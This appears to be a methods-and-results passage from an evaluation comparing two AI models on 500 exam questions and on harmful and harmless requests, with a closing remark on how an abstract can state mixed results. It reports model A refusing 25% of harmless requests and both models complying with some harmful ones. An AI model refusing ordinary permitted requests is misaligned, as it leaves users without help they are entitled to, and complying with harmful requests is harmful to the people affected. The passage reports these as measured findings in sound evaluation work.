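> We tested A (version a-2026-09) and B (version b-2026-08) through their developers' APIs from 2 to 13 November 2026, on 500 exam questions and 200 requests that a model should refuse. In the baseline, we requested temperature 0, medium reasoning effort and at most 4,096 output tokens, including thinking. Both APIs accepted these values, and short test answers varied far less at temperature 0 than at 1. We sent no system prompt and offered no tools, and the logs contain no tool calls or fallback responses. We ran every item five times. The exam program marked unfinished answers wrong, which affected 2% of A's answers and 12% of B's. A grading model labelled the responses to harmful requests, and two people who checked 100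 of its labels agreed with 94. A averaged 71% on the exam and B 66%, a lead of 5 points (paired 95% interval 0.8 to 9.2). We also tested four other conditions, all planned in advance. A led by 4 points at the default temperatures and by 3 with a reworded prompt, while B led by 1 with a 32,000-token limit, and all three intervals included zero. With web search and code execution, B led by 5 (0.8 to 9.2). We therefore don't claim that either model is more capable overall. A complied with 4% of harmful requests and B with 9%, and A's average rate was lower in all five conditions. At the default temperatures, however, each model complied at least once in five tries with 18 of the 200 requests. On 200 harmless requests, A refused 25% and B 2%. The prompts, settings and item-level results are in the supplementary files.

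Even an abstract can report both results accurately in one sentence: "A scored higher than B without tools and with answers limited to 4,096 tokens, but B scored higher when both could search the web and run code."
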